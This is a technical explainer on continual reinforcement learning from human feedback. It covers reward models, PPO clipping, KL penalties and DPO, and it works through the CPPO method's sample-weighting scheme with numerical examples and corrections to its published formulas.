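# Continual proximal policy optimisation and function regularisation in RLHF when human preferences change

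## RLHF and the problem of preferences that arrive in sequence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a hand-written measure of success. For a language model, the judgements are usually comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A second model learns to predict those choices and scores new responses, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. Developers usually run RLHF on one fixed set of comparisons. In continual RLHF, comparisons keep arriving, on new subjects or from people whose views have changed. The developer wants to update the model without repeating all the earlier training or losing what the model learned from it.

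Two methods for learning from preferences that arrive in sequence share a lead author. *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) introduces continual proximal policy optimisation, which puts separate weights on each response that the model generates during training. *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduces continual optimal policy regularisation, which drops reinforcement learning and keeps the model near target probabilities saved from earlier tasks. Both methods modify the standard RLHF pipeline and are hard to understand without knowing how it works.

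### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011 (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. Optimising a bad one tends to produce behaviour that scores well but that no one intended. Asking people to compare attempts avoids part of this difficulty, because they can often tell which of two attempts is better even when they could not do the task well themselves.

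The RLHF pipeline has three phases, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports how many prompts OpenAI used in each for its InstructGPT models. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses written by people (about 13,000 prompts). Next, labellers rank several responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from the rankings (33,000 prompts). OpenAI showed its labellers four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs of responses. The last phase, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model scores the responses in place of the labellers.

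Below, $s$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, and the pair $x=(s,y)$ is a *sample*. The *policy* $\pi(y\mid s)$ is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reward model $r(s,y)$ returns a single number.

Fitting that number to human choices takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The popular one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

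$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,y_1)}}{e^{r(s,y_1)}+e^{r(s,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(s,y_1)-r(s,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean an even chance that a person prefers either response. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance for the leader, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(s,y_w)-r(s,y_l))$ over all pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a lead of 1 costs 0.31, and the same pair ranked the wrong way round costs 1.31.

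The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes nothing, and a raw score has no meaning by itself. The labels are also noisy. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for labellers within it. The later stages of the pipeline optimise against a signal with roughly this accuracy.

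### Proximal policy optimisation

The usual algorithm for the third phase is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In each round, the policy generates a batch of responses, called rollouts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then makes several passes of gradient updates over the batch before discarding it. In CPPO's summarisation runs, each batch held 512 responses and PPO made four passes over it.

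Several passes over the same batch save computation, but they are risky. After the first update the policy is no longer the one that generated the data, and further updates on stale data can wreck it. PPO therefore tracks, for each token $y_i$ of a response, how far its probability has moved since generation:

$$\rho_i(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid s,y_{<i})}.$$

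Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters under training and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy that wrote the batch. (Most papers write $r$ for this ratio; $\rho$ keeps it apart from the reward.)

PPO also needs an estimate of how much each token contributed to the score. A value function $V$, often called the critic, predicts the eventual reward from a partial response. The *advantage* $A_i$ measures how much better the response turned out after token $i$ than $V$ predicted before it. If $V$ predicts 0.4 before the token and 0.9 after it, with no reward in between, the one-step estimate of the advantage is $0.9-0.4=0.5$. Practical implementations combine this estimate with those for later tokens, giving less weight to tokens further away.

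The clipped objective combines the two quantities:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}_i(\theta)=\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

The table shows five situations for a token to which $\pi_{\text{old}}$ assigned a probability of 0.10, with $\epsilon=0.2$ as in CPPO's experiments.

| Probability now | $\rho$ | $A$ | $\rho A$ | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the next update |
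|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1.1 | +2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | raises the probability |
| 0.13 | 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | raises the probability |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| 0.13 | 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | lowers the probability |

Once a good token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, it is past the limit of 0.12 and the minimum is the constant 2.4. The gradient of a constant is zero, so the token contributes nothing more to the update until the next batch. If updates for other tokens have raised a bad token's probability to 0.13, the minimum is the unclipped term, which still has a gradient to push the probability back down. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to continue a change that has already gone far enough, without blocking corrections.

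Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint, 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$, and 0.74 with the best variant that used a penalty instead of clipping. The experiment supports clipping as a stabiliser, but it used small networks controlling simulated bodies, so it isn't evidence about language or memory for earlier tasks.

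The critic also has to learn, so the full objective in CPPO's formulation of PPO subtracts the critic's squared prediction error, weighted by a coefficient $c$: $L^{\text{CLIP}}_i - c\,(V-V^{\text{target}})^2$.

Clipping limits the change per batch, but $\pi_{\text{old}}$ moves forward with every batch. A token that gains 20% each time has six times its original probability after ten batches. RLHF therefore adds a second restraint, towards a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that stays put, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The quantity that PPO maximises becomes

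$$r(s,y)-\kappa\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)}.$$

The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) explains that, in practice, the reward model's score is added only at the last token, while each token has its own penalty term. That paper used a fixed $\kappa$ of 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 with its larger reward models. CPPO's summarisation runs started from 0.1. OpenAI added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving.

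Most papers write $\beta$ for the KL coefficient, but CPPO uses that letter for something else, so here $\kappa$ always means the KL coefficient. $\beta(x)$ means CPPO's *retention weight*, which scales how strongly sample $x$ ties the policy to its earlier outputs, and $\alpha(x)$ sets how strongly the sample drives new learning.

### The optimal policy, and learning without a reward model

For any one prompt, RLHF with a KL penalty amounts to the problem

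$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(s,y)\big]-\kappa\,\text{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

which has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,y)}{\kappa}\Big).$$

$Z(s)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the result by solving it for $r$ and substituting that into the objective, which becomes $\kappa\log Z(s)-\kappa\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$, so no other policy does better.

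The coefficient $\kappa$ strongly affects the optimal policy. Suppose that the reference policy finds two responses equally likely and the first scores higher by 1. At $\kappa=1$, the optimal policy chooses the first response 73% of the time. At $\kappa=0.1$, the odds in favour of the first are about 22,000 to 1. PPO does not reach this optimum in practice, partly because it learns only from responses that the policy generates, but the formula shows which way training pushes the policy.

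It also opens a shortcut. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can read the formula backwards and express the reward through the policy:

$$r(s,y)=\kappa\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)}+\kappa\log Z(s).$$

Computing $Z(s)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(s)$ cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ by the policy under training gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

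$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\kappa\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid s)}-\kappa\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid s)}\right)\right].$$

This loss has the same form as the reward model's, but uses the policy's own log-probabilities instead of scores. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Training doesn't require a separate reward model or any newly generated responses. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. However, the loss on any one pair keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, without ever reaching a minimum, and this weakness becomes important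 when training continues for many rounds.

### Preferences in sequence

Zhang and colleagues define the continual problem in CPPO as follows. Tasks $T_1, T_2, \dots$ arrive in order, each with a set of human comparisons and a set of prompts $S_t$. The first policy $\pi_0$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. At task $t$ the developer updates the reward model on the new comparisons to obtain $r_t$, starts the new policy $\pi_t$ from the finished $\pi_{t-1}$, and trains it against $r_t$. The goal is a single policy that does well on everything so far:

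$$\max_\theta\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_t,\ y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_t(s,y)\big].$$

CPPO assumes that the old data are unavailable, so at task $T$ the developer can evaluate only the last term of the sum. Every continual method must therefore replace the earlier terms with something it can compute.

This goal sums scores from reward models that have no common scale. Under Bradley–Terry, strong agreement among labellers produces wide gaps between scores, so a task with consistent labellers will tend to weigh more in the sum than one with divided labellers. The sum also treats every old preference as still valid. That suits a model that learns to summarise posts about relationships and then posts about cooking, but it suits the paper's motivating example less well. During the COVID-19 pandemic, official policy and public opinion changed from stage to stage, and the paper argues that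 an assistant should follow the current ones. A policy that maximises the sum would still earn reward for the superseded answers.

Without a countermeasure, training on a sequence of tasks leads to *catastrophic forgetting*, a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones. All tasks share the same parameters, and nothing in the updates for a new task preserves performance on the old ones. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a model that learned to summarise Reddit posts about relationships, then posts from other forums. In the example post, a woman writes that her boyfriend spends all his free time with friends. After the second task, plain PPO produced a summary in which the boyfriend "has been with his boyfriend for three years". They attribute the error to the near-absence of the word "boyfriend" from the second set of posts. This single hand-picked case,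 from the small version of GPT-2, illustrates the failure without measuring its extent. Model size probably matters, since *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that larger models are much less prone to catastrophic forgetting.

Mild forgetting occurs even in a single round of RLHF. OpenAI found that PPO made its models worse on some public language benchmarks, and countered this by mixing gradients from the original pretraining text into the PPO updates.

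One might expect the KL penalty to take care of the problem. In COPR's version of the task the previous policy serves as the reference, so the optimal policy for task $t$ is

$$\pi_t^*(y\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{t-1}(y\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_t(s,y)}{\kappa}\Big).$$

If each round reached its exact optimum on every prompt, the second policy would be proportional to $\pi_0\exp((r_1+r_2)/\kappa)$, so the new reward would add to the old one without erasing it. Real training falls short of this because the second round draws its prompts only from $S_2$. The ordinary penalty compares the new and old policies on those prompts but not on $S_1$, so parameter updates can change the policy's behaviour on $S_1$ without being penalised.

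Increasing the penalty weight $\kappa$ does not solve the problem either. A very strong penalty keeps the policy close to where it was, so it forgets little but also learns little; a very weak one has the opposite effect. Continual learning researchers call this the stability–plasticity dilemma, where stability means retaining old knowledge and plasticity means being able to acquire new knowledge. (Stability here does not refer to the stability of a training run.) Changing a single number like $\kappa$ only moves the policy along this trade-off. CPPO uses weights that differ from sample to sample, which aims to improve both retention and learning.

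The severity of the trade-off depends on the sequence. In *task-incremental* learning, the kind of task changes. Zhang and colleagues built such a sequence for COPR from three tasks, which were answering questions, summarising Reddit posts and completing film reviews in a positive tone. In *domain-incremental* learning, only the subject matter changes. CPPO's main experiment does this by using relationship posts first and then posts from 28 other categories.

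People's preferences may change little when the subject changes, so the CPPO paper also builds a harder domain sequence from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which covers 18 Reddit forums. It trains a separate reward model on each forum, tests each model on all 18, and sorts the forums into three groups of six to maximise the drop in accuracy between groups. The first group includes forums for simple explanations and debate, and the last includes forums for legal advice, baking and veterinary questions.

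### Why not retrain on everything?

The obvious remedy is *iterated RLHF*, in which the developer retrains the reward model and the policy from scratch on all the preference data whenever new data arrive. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, updated both models roughly once a week with fresh feedback, and their crowdworkers clearly preferred the results. They did this to improve the reward model, not because preferences had changed. A reward model trained only on the responses of an early, weaker policy becomes unreliable on better ones, and redeploying the improved policy let them collect comparisons between better responses. In the continual setting, iterated RLHF serves mainly as a point of comparison, and the COPR paper treats it as an upper bound on what a continual method can achieve.

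The CPPO paper argues against routinely retraining on all the preferences collected so far, citing the computation required, data privacy and missing data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls iterated RLHF effective but expensive and time-consuming. The total work also grows faster than the number of batches. If preferences arrive in ten equal batches, training once on each takes ten batches' worth of work, while retraining on everything at each arrival takes $1+2+\dots+10=55$.

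Retraining raises a privacy problem because it requires the developer to store preference data indefinitely. These data contain what users typed, including text that a user or a contract may later require the developer to delete. OpenAI had to filter personal information out of its InstructGPT training prompts.

Missing data is the simplest and perhaps the strongest case. The CPPO paper gives the example of a developer who adapts an open model such as Vicuna to a special field such as games. This developer has no access to the data behind the original model, and spending more money would not fix that.

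These reasons apply much more to some developers than to others. A laboratory that gathered its own comparisons usually still has them, and Anthropic's weekly schedule in 2022 shows that a well-funded laboratory could make frequent updates on accumulated feedback. The CPPO paper reports the time taken by the method's additional step, but not by the retraining it would replace, so the size of the saving is argued rather than measured. CPPO keeps no earlier data, whereas COPR keeps a small part of each earlier dataset in a replay buffer. This rules COPR out for a developer who never had the data and leaves some of the privacy problem in place for everyone else.

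## How CPPO weights each sample

CPPO keeps PPO's clipped objective but multiplies it for each response x by a weight α(x), and adds a penalty for departing from the earlier policy, weighted by β(x). Some responses can therefore push the policy strongly towards the new preferences while doing little to keep it close to the earlier policy, and others can do the reverse. Zhang and colleagues arrive at this design by modifying a standard continual-learning objective in several steps.

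### From one penalty to two weights

The starting objective rewards the policy on the new task's prompts and penalises it for changing on the old ones:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_t,\ y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_t(s,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_{t-1}}\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{t-1}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The second term covers exactly what the ordinary KL penalty misses, because it compares the two policies on prompts from the previous task.

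The next step narrows both terms. Language models can produce a vast number of responses but usually generate text in ways that favour the probable ones, so Zhang and colleagues argue that reward matters most on responses that the new policy is likely to write. They also see no reason to preserve everything about the old policy, only its tendency to write responses that score well. This gives

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_1}\big[r_t(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_2}\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{t-1}\big).$$

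For new prompts, $D_1$ contains the new policy's responses whose probability is more than $k$ standard deviations above the mean. For old prompts, $D_2$ contains the old policy's responses whose reward is more than $k$ standard deviations above the mean. The experiments use $k=0.85$. The rewards in $D_2$ come from the new reward model, which is assumed to score responses to old prompts much as the previous one did. This assumption fails when people's preferences about those responses have changed.

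It also makes little sense to restrict the KL divergence to the responses in $D_2$, because the divergence for a prompt already sums over every possible response. The restriction becomes meaningful only when CPPO replaces the divergence with $L^{\text{KR}}$, which penalises each response by the squared difference between the two policies' log-probabilities for its tokens.

Zhang and colleagues then convert the objective into a form that PPO can optimise. They write membership of each set as an indicator function, which is 1 for responses in the set and 0 for all others. They reweight responses from the old policy by the probability ratio, put the advantage in place of the reward, and add clipping and the critic's squared error $L^{\text{VF}}$:

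$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[I_{D_1}(x)\,L^{\text{CLIP}}_i-I_{D_2}(x)\,L^{\text{KR}}_i-c\,L^{\text{VF}}_i\big].$$

This conversion drops the old prompts. The derivation in the paper's appendix averages both terms over responses from $\pi_{t-1}$ without specifying which prompts they answer, and the published algorithm generates responses only to prompts from the new task because CPPO assumes that the old data are unavailable. Like the ordinary KL penalty, CPPO's penalty therefore doesn't measure drift on old prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that common policy optimisation methods forget because they measure drift on current data, while the damage occurs on earlier tasks. This mismatch should matter less when old and new prompts are similar, as two sets of Reddit posts are, because holding the policy steady on one set then partly protects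 its behaviour on the other.

Zhang and colleagues reject the version with indicators as impractical on the ground that samples in $D_1$ and $D_2$ are rare. They cite Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can exceed its mean by $k$ standard deviations:

$$P(X>\mu+k\sigma)\le\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

At $k=0.85$ the right-hand side is $1/1.7225\approx0.58$. The inequality therefore allows more than half of all samples to be in $D_1$, so it can't show that they are rare. A 5% bound would require $k\approx4.4$. If the probabilities followed a normal distribution, 19.8% would lie above the threshold, or about 101 responses in a batch of 512.

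A better argument for dropping the indicators is the amount of data they waste. If probability and reward were independent and normal, a response would miss both thresholds $0.802\times0.802\approx64\%$ of the time. The policy would learn nothing from those responses, although the developer has already paid to generate and score them. CPPO instead gives every response two positive weights:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_i\big[\alpha(x)\,L^{\text{CLIP}}_i-\beta(x)\,L^{\text{KR}}_i-c\,L^{\text{VF}}_i\big].$$

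Formally, the version with indicators is a special case of this one, but CPPO's weights sometimes favour different terms than the indicators do. For a response with low probability and high reward, the indicators would set α to 0 and β to 1, whereas CPPO raises α and lowers β. CPPO's choice is more sensible, because a policy that learned only from its likely responses could hardly learn a good unlikely one. But because of this mismatch, the derivation supports the general idea of separate weights, not CPPO's particular weights.

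### Five types of response

CPPO weights each response by comparing its probability and reward with the batch means. Either value counts as high if it is at least $k$ standard deviations above its mean, and as low if it is at least $k$ below. The combinations of probability and reward sort responses into five types.

| Type | Probability | Reward | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance | high | high | raise | raise |
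| Overfitting | high | low | raise | lower |
| High-variance | low | high | raise | lower |
| Noisy | low | low | lower | lower |
| Normal | at least one of the two is neither high nor low | | keep at 1 | keep at 1 |

A high-performance response is one that the policy already tends to write and that scores well. Zhang and colleagues want to consolidate it, so they strengthen both learning and retention for it.

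In CPPO, a response is called overfitting when the policy gives it a high probability but its reward is low. Learning lowers that probability, while the retention penalty would keep it high, so the learning weight α rises and the retention weight β falls. The weights change in the same way for high-variance responses, which have a high reward but a low probability, because learning makes them more likely while retention would keep them rare.

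Noisy responses have low probability and low reward. Zhang and colleagues suspect that learning from them encourages over-optimisation against the reward model, so they weaken both terms. Ignoring a bad response does little harm if the policy seldom produces it. The remaining responses are classed as normal and train as they would with both weights set to 1.

The sign of the advantage determines whether a response becomes more or less likely, and the weight α only scales the update. Suppose the mean reward in the batch is 2.0, and a response to a hard prompt earns 0.9 when the critic predicted 0.4. CPPO can classify this response as overfitting because 0.9 is low for the batch, but its advantage is positive because the reward exceeds the critic's prediction. A larger α would then make the response more likely, which is the opposite of the stated aim. Comparing rewards across prompts is also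 a weakness because Bradley–Terry scores for different prompts have no common zero point.

If probability and reward were independent and normally distributed, each would lie more than 0.85 standard deviations from its mean for 39.5% of responses. Both would do so for $0.395^2\approx15.6\%$ of responses, and the scheme would affect only these. The other 84.4% would be classed as normal and keep a weight of 1. Each of the other types would make up $0.198^2\approx3.9\%$ of responses, or about 20 in a batch of 512.

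In real batches, probability and reward are likely to be correlated, because training tends to make high-scoring responses more probable. With perfect correlation, the share of normal samples would fall to about 60%, and the rest would split evenly between high-performance and noisy responses. Even then, CPPO would treat most of the batch as PPO with a uniform retention penalty would.

### The heuristic weights

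The first version of CPPO sets the weights with fixed formulas. They are easier to read with two standardised distances,

$$u=\frac{P(x)-\mu_P}{k\,\sigma_P},\qquad v=\frac{R(x)-\mu_R}{k\,\sigma_R},$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of the response and $R(x)$ its reward. A value of 1 or more counts as high, and a value of −1 or less counts as low. In the summarisation experiments, the weights have an upper bound of 2.5 and a lower bound of 0.5.

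For example, if a batch has a mean reward of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, the reward cut-offs are 1.15 and 2.85. If $P(x)$ is the average probability per token, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the probability cut-offs are 0.315 and 0.485.

| Type | $P$ | $R$ | $u$ | $v$ | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance | 0.52 | 3.7 | 1.41 | 2.00 | min(2.5, $u$) = 1.41 | min(2.5, $v$) = 2.00 |
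| Overfitting | 0.52 | 0.9 | 1.41 | −1.29 | min(2.5, $u$) = 1.41 | max(0.5, 2 + $v$) = 0.71 |
| High-variance (corrected) | 0.28 | 3.7 | −1.41 | 2.00 | min(2.5, −$u$) = 1.41 | max(0.5, 2 − $v$) = 0.50 |
| Noisy | 0.28 | 0.9 | −1.41 | −1.29 | max(0.5, 2 + $u$) = 0.59 | max(0.5, 2 + $v$) = 0.71 |
| Normal | 0.52 | 2.4 | 1.41 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |

The balance between learning and retention depends on the ratio of the learning weight α to the retention weight β. α is 2.8 times β for the high-variance response, so learning dominates, but only 0.7 times β for the high-performance response, so the policy changes little.

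The high-variance row above differs from the published one, which repeats the overfitting formulas: min(2.5, $u$) for α and max(0.5, 2 + $v$) for β. For the response in the example, the published formulas would give an α of −1.41 and a β of 4.00. These values contradict the strategy for high-variance responses and violate both the requirement that weights be positive and the upper bound of 2.5. A negative α would also reverse the clipped objective, so the update would make a good response less likely. Clipping would not prevent this, because for a token with a positive advantage it limits only increases in probability.

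The corrected row mirrors the published formulas so that α grows as probability falls and β shrinks as reward rises. Both weights equal 1 at the cut-offs, as they do for the other types. The error is most likely a copying slip in the table, and the experiments may well have used the right formulas. Only the code could confirm this. OpenI, a Chinese code-sharing platform, lists a repository named CPPO.

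The formulas also make the weights jump suddenly. A response with a reward of 3.7 and a probability of 0.484 is normal, so its retention weight is 1. At a probability of 0.486 it becomes high-performance, and its retention weight doubles to 2. The jump occurs because neither weight changes until a response passes both cut-offs, and by then its reward or probability can be far beyond its own cut-off. Small fluctuations in the batch mean can therefore change a response's weights considerably.

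Zhang and colleagues also want each weight to average 1 over the batch, so that CPPO shifts emphasis between samples without changing the total. The heuristic formulas do not enforce this but come close. With independent normal values and the corrected row, the averages are about 1.06 for α and 0.98 for β.

### Which probability?

The example used the average probability per token, but the paper defines $P(x)$ only as the "generation probability" of a response. That phrase could also mean the raw probability of the whole sequence or its logarithm, and the choice affects which types can occur.

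Raw probabilities are tiny and extremely uneven. With an average probability of 0.40 per token, a response of 50 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-20}$, and a response ten tokens shorter is nearly 10,000 times as probable. Consider four responses with probabilities of $10^{-14}$, $10^{-16}$, $10^{-18}$ and $10^{-20}$. The first dominates both the mean, about $2.5\times10^{-15}$, and the standard deviation, about $4.3\times10^{-15}$. The lower cut-off is

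$$2.5\times10^{-15}-0.85\times4.3\times10^{-15}\approx-1.1\times10^{-15}.$$

Probabilities cannot be negative, so no response in this batch can count as having low probability. This happens whenever the standard deviation exceeds 1.18 times the mean. The high-variance and noisy types are then empty, and responses that would have belonged to them are classed as normal. The faulty formula for high-variance responses would therefore never be used.

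Taking base-10 logarithms avoids the problem. The four values become −14, −16, −18 and −20, with cut-offs at about −15.1 and −18.9, so the first response counts as high and the last as low. But the logarithm of a whole sequence's probability still depends on length, because each extra token lowers it. Short summaries would tend to count as probable and long ones as improbable, regardless of the policy's confidence in the individual words. Averaging the logarithms over tokens removes most of this effect.

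The per-token average fits the stated purpose best, and PPO already computes the required logarithms for its probability ratio. It is therefore a reasonable choice for anyone implementing CPPO, though the published results may have used a different calculation. Outside the original paper, the developers of *AIF-Gen*, a platform that generates synthetic preference data, tested CPPO alongside PPO and DPO on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters.

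### The learnable weights

Zhang and colleagues considered the fixed formulas too rigid for a training process that keeps changing, so their second version fits new weights for every batch. It uses two adjustable parameters for each response, one for α and one for β, so a summarisation batch of 512 responses has 1,024. CPPO discards these parameters before the next batch. A sigmoid function keeps every weight between 0.5 and 2.5.

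The fitting starts from the table of types and turns each "raise" or "lower" into an inequality. A noisy response, for example, should have a smaller α than a normal one, so $\alpha_{\text{noisy}}-\alpha_{\text{norm}}$ should be negative. CPPO adds up all such differences, multiplies them by a coefficient $\tau=0.1$, and adds a penalty for moving any weight away from 1. After collecting the terms, the loss is

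$$\begin{aligned}L_{\text{coef}}={}&\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha-1)^2+(\beta-1)^2\big]\\&+\tau\big(2\alpha_{\text{norm}}-\alpha_{\text{perf}}-\alpha_{\text{over}}-\alpha_{\text{var}}+\alpha_{\text{noisy}}\big)\\&+\tau\big(-2\beta_{\text{norm}}-\beta_{\text{perf}}+\beta_{\text{over}}+\beta_{\text{var}}+\beta_{\text{noisy}}\big).\end{aligned}$$

The linear terms keep pulling the types apart even after every inequality holds, and the squared terms limit how far they go. Zhang and colleagues minimise the loss by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but its minimum has a simple formula. Suppose that $\alpha_{\text{noisy}}$ stands for the mean α of the noisy responses, and likewise for the other types. Let $p_j$ be type $j$'s share of the batch and $c_j$ the number in front of its weight in the linear terms. Setting the derivative to zero gives

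$$w_j=1-\frac{\tau\,c_j}{2p_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the α or β for that type. If the result lies outside the bounds, the best value is the nearest bound. For the high-performance type, $c_j=-1$ and $p_j=0.039$, so $\alpha=1+0.1/(2\times0.039)\approx2.28$.

The paper does not specify how the linear terms average over responses, and the result depends heavily on this choice. Averaging every term over the whole batch instead makes each response count equally in the linear and squared terms, so the shares cancel and the minimum becomes $1-\tau c_j/2$. The table compares the two readings, using the shares from the independent normal case.

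| Type | Share | α, averaged by type | β, averaged by type | α, averaged over batch | β, averaged over batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance | 3.9% | 2.28 | 2.28 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Overfitting | 3.9% | 2.28 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| High-variance | 3.9% | 2.28 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Noisy | 3.9% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Normal | 84.4% | 0.88 | 1.12 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

Averaging over the whole batch breaks two of the inequalities that the loss should enforce, because it gives noisy responses a larger α than normal ones and high-performance responses a smaller β than normal ones. Averaging by type satisfies all the inequalities here, and does so whenever normal responses are more than twice as common as either noisy or high-performance ones. Averaging by type is therefore the more plausible reading.

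Neither reading keeps the weights of normal responses at 1, although the strategy is to leave those responses alone. The coefficients of the α terms add up to zero, as do those of the β terms, so when no weight reaches a bound, averaging by type makes α and β each average exactly 1 over the batch. Because α is raised for three types and lowered for only one, it must fall below 1 for the normal type. The effect on each response is small, but normal responses make up 84% of the batch. Their α is only 0.79 times their β, so the policy learns a little more cautiously from most of the batch than it would under the heuristic formulas.

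At the minimum, the learnable version gives every response of a given type the same weights, so a reward just above the cut-off counts as much as an exceptional one. The fixed formulas instead weight responses by their distance from the mean. The learnable weights vary between batches with the share of each type, and rarer types get more extreme weights. If the loss calls for a higher α, a type reaches the upper bound of 2.5 when it makes up 3.3% of the batch or less, which is 17 responses out of 512. If the loss calls for a lower weight, the type already reaches the lower bound at a share of 10%. The learnable weights are fitted to the proportions of a batch, and the fitting doesn't test whether they improved the policy or reduced forgetting.

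The coefficient $\tau$ controls the spread of α. With averaging by type, $\tau=0.01$ would give the three raised types an α of only 1.13. At $\tau=1$, α for normal responses would fall to the lower bound, the same value as for noisy ones.

The actual weights may differ from these values if SGD stops before reaching the minimum. Zhang and colleagues aimed only for weights that satisfy the inequalities, and they report a learning rate of 0.01 but not the number of steps. The parameters' starting values could also matter. If they were all zero, the sigmoid would start every weight at 1.5, halfway between the bounds.

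### The algorithm and its cost

For each new task, CPPO first updates the reward model on the new comparisons, using memory aware synapses (MAS), a method that discourages changes to parameters that were important for earlier tasks. It then runs PPO's usual rounds on prompts from the new task, but after scoring each batch it also computes α and β for each response, either with the fixed formulas or by minimising the fitting loss. It holds both constant during the gradient updates on that batch. CPPO adds its retention penalty to PPO's existing restraints: it keeps clipping, and its settings still include a coefficient for the ordinary KL penalty.

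The published pseudocode leaves some details unclear. It cites the equation with indicator functions for the gradient updates, even though α and β have just been computed, so the citation is probably a numbering slip. It also uses the final policy from the previous task to generate every response. Taken literally, this means clipping would be relative to that fixed policy for the entire task, with no incentive to raise a good token's probability more than 20% above its value under that policy. Zhang and colleagues state that the remaining steps match PPO, which suggests that the policy being trained generates each new batch.

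The strength of the retention penalty is also unclear. The paper's settings include a "reg-coef" of 0.1, which it does not explain. This might be τ, which has the same value, or a multiplier on the whole retention penalty. If it is a multiplier, a β of 1 would apply only a tenth of the penalty in the objective.

Fitting the weights adds little computation. With the small version of GPT-2, it took about 8 seconds per batch, while generating the responses took about 400 seconds. With GPT-2 XL, generation took about 1,600 seconds, but fitting still took about 8 because the number of weights depends on the batch size, not the size of the model.

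These ratios depend on how slow generation was. Even the small model needed about 0.8 seconds for each summary of at most 50 tokens, so the 8 seconds would be more noticeable if generation were faster. A developer could avoid almost all of those 8 seconds by calculating the minimum directly, which takes one division for each weight of each type. Zhang and colleagues also report that fitting the weights and computing the retention penalty used more memory than PPO, but they describe the increase as modest.

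## Penalties that hold a policy to its old outputs

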